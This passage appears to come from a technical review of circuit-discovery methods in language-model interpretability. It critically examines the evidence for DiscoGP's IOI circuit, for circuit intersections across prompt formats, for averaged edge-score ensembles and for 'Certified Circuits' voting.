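In this circuit, the head's query and key inputs are empty, so under zero ablation it attends equally to every position. The MLP reads only the input, so the value it supplies for each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sentence. The head averages these values, and the average contains almost no information about who gave what to whom. The clearest remaining difference between the names is that "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once.

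To pick "Mary", the circuit would have to lower a name's score each time the name occurs. Wang and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 does something like this in the full model. It is one of two heads that lower the scores of the names they attend to, and on normal prompts it usually lowers the score of the right answer. So the three-edge circuit may get its 86.7% by penalizing repeated names, using a head that has nearly the opposite effect in the full model.

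This explanation is an inference from the wiring. One could easily test it by adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, so that both names occur twice, and keeping only the prompts that the full model still gets right. The accuracy of a circuit that counts names should then fall to about 50%.

If it does, the twenty runs may agree for a reason other than a shared mechanism. They all used the same loss and the same ablation, and counting names may be an easy way to get a low loss under that ablation. Intersecting the runs removes differences caused by the seed, but it keeps any shortcut common to all of them.

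### Is any of the three edges indispensable?

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving every other edge in place.

| Removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP | 99.9% |
| MLP → head | 99.9% |
| Head → output | 99.8% |
| MLP → head and head → output | 31.6% |
| Input → MLP and head → output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP and MLP → head | 31.3% |
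| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge changes almost nothing, while removing any two is about as bad as removing all three. Without all three, accuracy is 31%, so the model prefers the wrong name on more than two thirds of the prompts. The paper describes this accuracy as close to chance, but chance is 50% with two names.

The drop is also hard to explain from the wiring. Cutting the head → output edge changes the final sum but no earlier node. The model is 99.9% accurate without the MLP → head edge and 31.6% accurate without both edges. The only difference between these two models is the head's direct contribution to the output, computed without the MLP's values. Removing that altered contribution would have to lower accuracy by 68 points, although removing the head's normal contribution lowers it by 0.2 points. This isn't impossible, but the measurement should be replicated, with logit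 differences reported as well as accuracy.

From these results and some further searches, Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the edges is indispensable. For the full model's behaviour this is well supported, because the model does equally well without any one of them. (It isn't true of the three-edge circuit itself, which is a single path and stops responding to the prompt if any edge is cut.)

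They also claim that good circuits can avoid each of these edges, but the evidence for this is mixed. Deleting all three from their existing circuits lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned the three edges and searched again, no circuit for the whole task got above 80%. The three edges alone do better than that, even though all the other 32,488 edges were available to the new search.

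They argue that the three edges only seem necessary because IOI mixes two kinds of sentence. In ABBA sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the correct name comes first. BABA sentences open with "When John and Mary" instead, so the correct name comes second. Searching separately for each kind, still without the three edges, they found circuits that work well with less than 3.5% of the edges.

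But separating the templates makes the task easier. A circuit can always answer with the first name if every sentence is ABBA, or the second if every sentence is BABA, without detecting which name is repeated. These shortcuts fail on the mixed task, so the template circuits don't show that the mixed task can be done without the three edges. Running the ABBA circuit on BABA sentences would reveal the shortcut, because a circuit that copies the first name would be wrong nearly every time.

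The three edges also belong to the 11-edge intersection, so none of the twenty circuits in that series avoids any of them, even though training penalized reuse. The missing experiment is to ban one edge at a time and search again on mixed sentences. If accuracy returns to nearly 100% each time, the broader claim holds for single edges, and the failure when all three are banned means only that a circuit needs at least one or two of them.

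A failed search doesn't prove that the three edges are necessary either. It shows only that DiscoGP didn't find a good circuit without them using zero ablation and the chosen settings, and another method might find one.

### An intersection across two prompt formats

Bhaskar and colleagues trained two circuits in CodeLlama-13B to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They used an instruction in the prompt for one and three worked examples for the other. They then tested the intersection, the edges that both circuits share, as a circuit of its own.

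| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared circuit performs worse in both formats than either of the circuits it comes from. Compared with the circuit trained on each format, it scores 6.75 points lower with the instruction and 19 points lower with worked examples. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from such gaps that a complete account needs additional components.

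Each circuit also works fairly well in the format it wasn't trained on, which supports the paper's claim that the two formats share a mechanism, independently of the intersection result. The intersection result lacks a control. Taking the intersection removes 388 edges from the instruction circuit, and we don't know how much accuracy would be lost by removing the 388 weakest edges, or 388 at random. If the shared edges did no better than the edges left after either of those removals, their accuracy would reflect the quality of the parent circuit more than anything the formats have in common. It would also help to know the share of expressions whose answer is "False", since a circuit that always gives the more common answer can score above 50%.

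A few more seeds per format would also allow a better rule than strict intersection, such as keeping the edges that appear in most runs of each format.

### Averaging scores from several methods

Voting on finished circuits discards information about how close each edge came to being included. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, instead combined edge scores before choosing a circuit, using runs that differed in method rather than seed. They tried the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum (which acts like a union) and the minimum (which acts like an intersection). The plain mean worked best.

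One ensemble averages three variants of edge attribution patching and contains no trained mask. A second system first computes attribution scores, then uses them to set the starting values for Edge Pruning. It ranks the edges within each layer by the size of their scores and converts the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge. For GPT-2 small, it scales these probabilities so that the starting sparsity is about 90%, then trains the gates for 1,000 steps. Every edge remains available during training, unlike in a warm start that discards low-scoring edges.

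The largest ensemble averages the three attribution variants and the trained mask. Attribution scores are negative for edges that hurt the task, but trained gates have no sign, so before averaging, the program gives each gate a sign based on the attribution score or the gradient of the loss.

The benchmark's private test set covers IOI on GPT-2 small, IOI on Qwen2.5-0.5B and multiple-choice questions on Qwen. The performance score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The distance score measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better.

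| Method | Trained mask? | GPT-2 IOI | Qwen IOI | Qwen multiple choice | Average performance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attribution method | No | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Mean of three attribution methods | No | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning with warm start | Yes | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all four | One of four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

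Mondorf and colleagues report gains from both ways of combining methods. On the private test set, however, the mean of three attribution methods has the same average performance as the best single method, because a large loss on multiple-choice questions offsets the gains on IOI. Nearly all the benefit of the trained mask comes from GPT-2. Averaging all four methods is the only combination that improves on the best single method in every performance column.

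The ensemble is better than the single method at ranking useful edges but not at reproducing the model's behaviour, since its distance score is no better to two decimals.

The same averaging could combine seeds by taking each gate's mean over several runs before rounding. An edge whose gate is 0.45 in every run would rank above one that reaches 0.6 in a single run and is closed in the rest, whereas a union of the rounded masks would keep only the second. But two interchangeable edges, each kept by half of the runs, would both average 0.5. A single smooth mask can have the same tie, and a threshold handles it just as badly in both cases.

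### Votes over random subsets of the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) takes a vote across runs on many versions of the dataset. Each run deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and searches for a circuit using the rest. After 1,000 runs, the method includes an edge if its inclusion probability is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95, and excludes it if its exclusion probability is reliably above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains, which in practice also leaves the edge out.

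The vote comes with a guarantee about small changes to the data. Suppose someone changes $r$ of the examples. A run that deletes all of them gives the same circuit as before, and this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. An edge's share of the vote can therefore change by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. An edge above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge 0.5 ,$$

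which gives the certified number of changes

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the values used for images, $r$ is 1. Within this limit, the bound proves only that an edge in the circuit keeps its majority, which is weaker than the claim by Anani and colleagues that the circuit stays unchanged. One changed image could lower an edge's share from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority but below the threshold, so the edge would drop out of the circuit.

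The language experiments certify up to 59 changes, with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ and 100 prompts per task. At that rate a run uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of draws contain none. The experiments can certify this many changes because a run with so little data rarely includes a changed prompt. But with so many empty draws, an edge can't get 95% of the votes unless the program treats those draws specially, and the value of the guarantee depends on how it does so.

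For GPT-2 small, the base method is attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points. For image models, the base method scores individual neurons. None of these runs trains a mask. On IOI, the voted circuit reaches 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary attribution circuit needs 30%. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the voted circuit scores 91% and the ordinary one 85%.

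These comparisons have the selection problem described under restarts. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ and report the most accurate one for each set of test prompts, whereas for the ordinary method they chose only the circuit size. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 91% and 85% is six prompts. Selection probably explains only part of the reduction in size on IOI, because the reduction is so large.

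For images, they also compare the certified circuits with a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 draws. The majority vote beats a single search, and the stricter threshold does better still. But they measure the accuracy of each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that predicts "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On one set of difficult images, the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, which suggests that the circuits have become biased towards their own class. Testing them on images of other classes as well would show how much of the gain is real.

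The vote does make the result reproducible. Over 40 repetitions of the whole procedure on 100 image classes, the average IoU between certified circuits was 0.973. A vote over enough runs usually does this, because each edge's share of the votes settles near its true inclusion probability, and only edges close to the threshold can still be included in one repetition and excluded in another.

Such a threshold would probably harm trained masks more than it harms attribution scores. Attribution patching scores each edge separately in the intact model, so two edges that do the same job get similar scores, and a run tends to keep both or neither. Mask training penalizes every edge a mask keeps, so a trained mask tends to keep only one of the two. If the choice varies from run to run, each edge gets about half of the votes, and the method abstains on both even though every run kept one of them.

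Repeated draws also take much longer with learned masks, because a mask has to be trained again for every draw. With attribution scores for images, 1,000 draws take only 2.4 times as long as one search, because the program computes each image's scores once and reuses them. At the speed of Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small, 1,000 mask training runs would take about 32 days on one GPU. Fewer runs are enough when they all agree, but certifying edges at $\tau = 0.9$ with the same 99.9% confidence in a graph of 32,491 edges still takes about 165 runs, or a little over five days.
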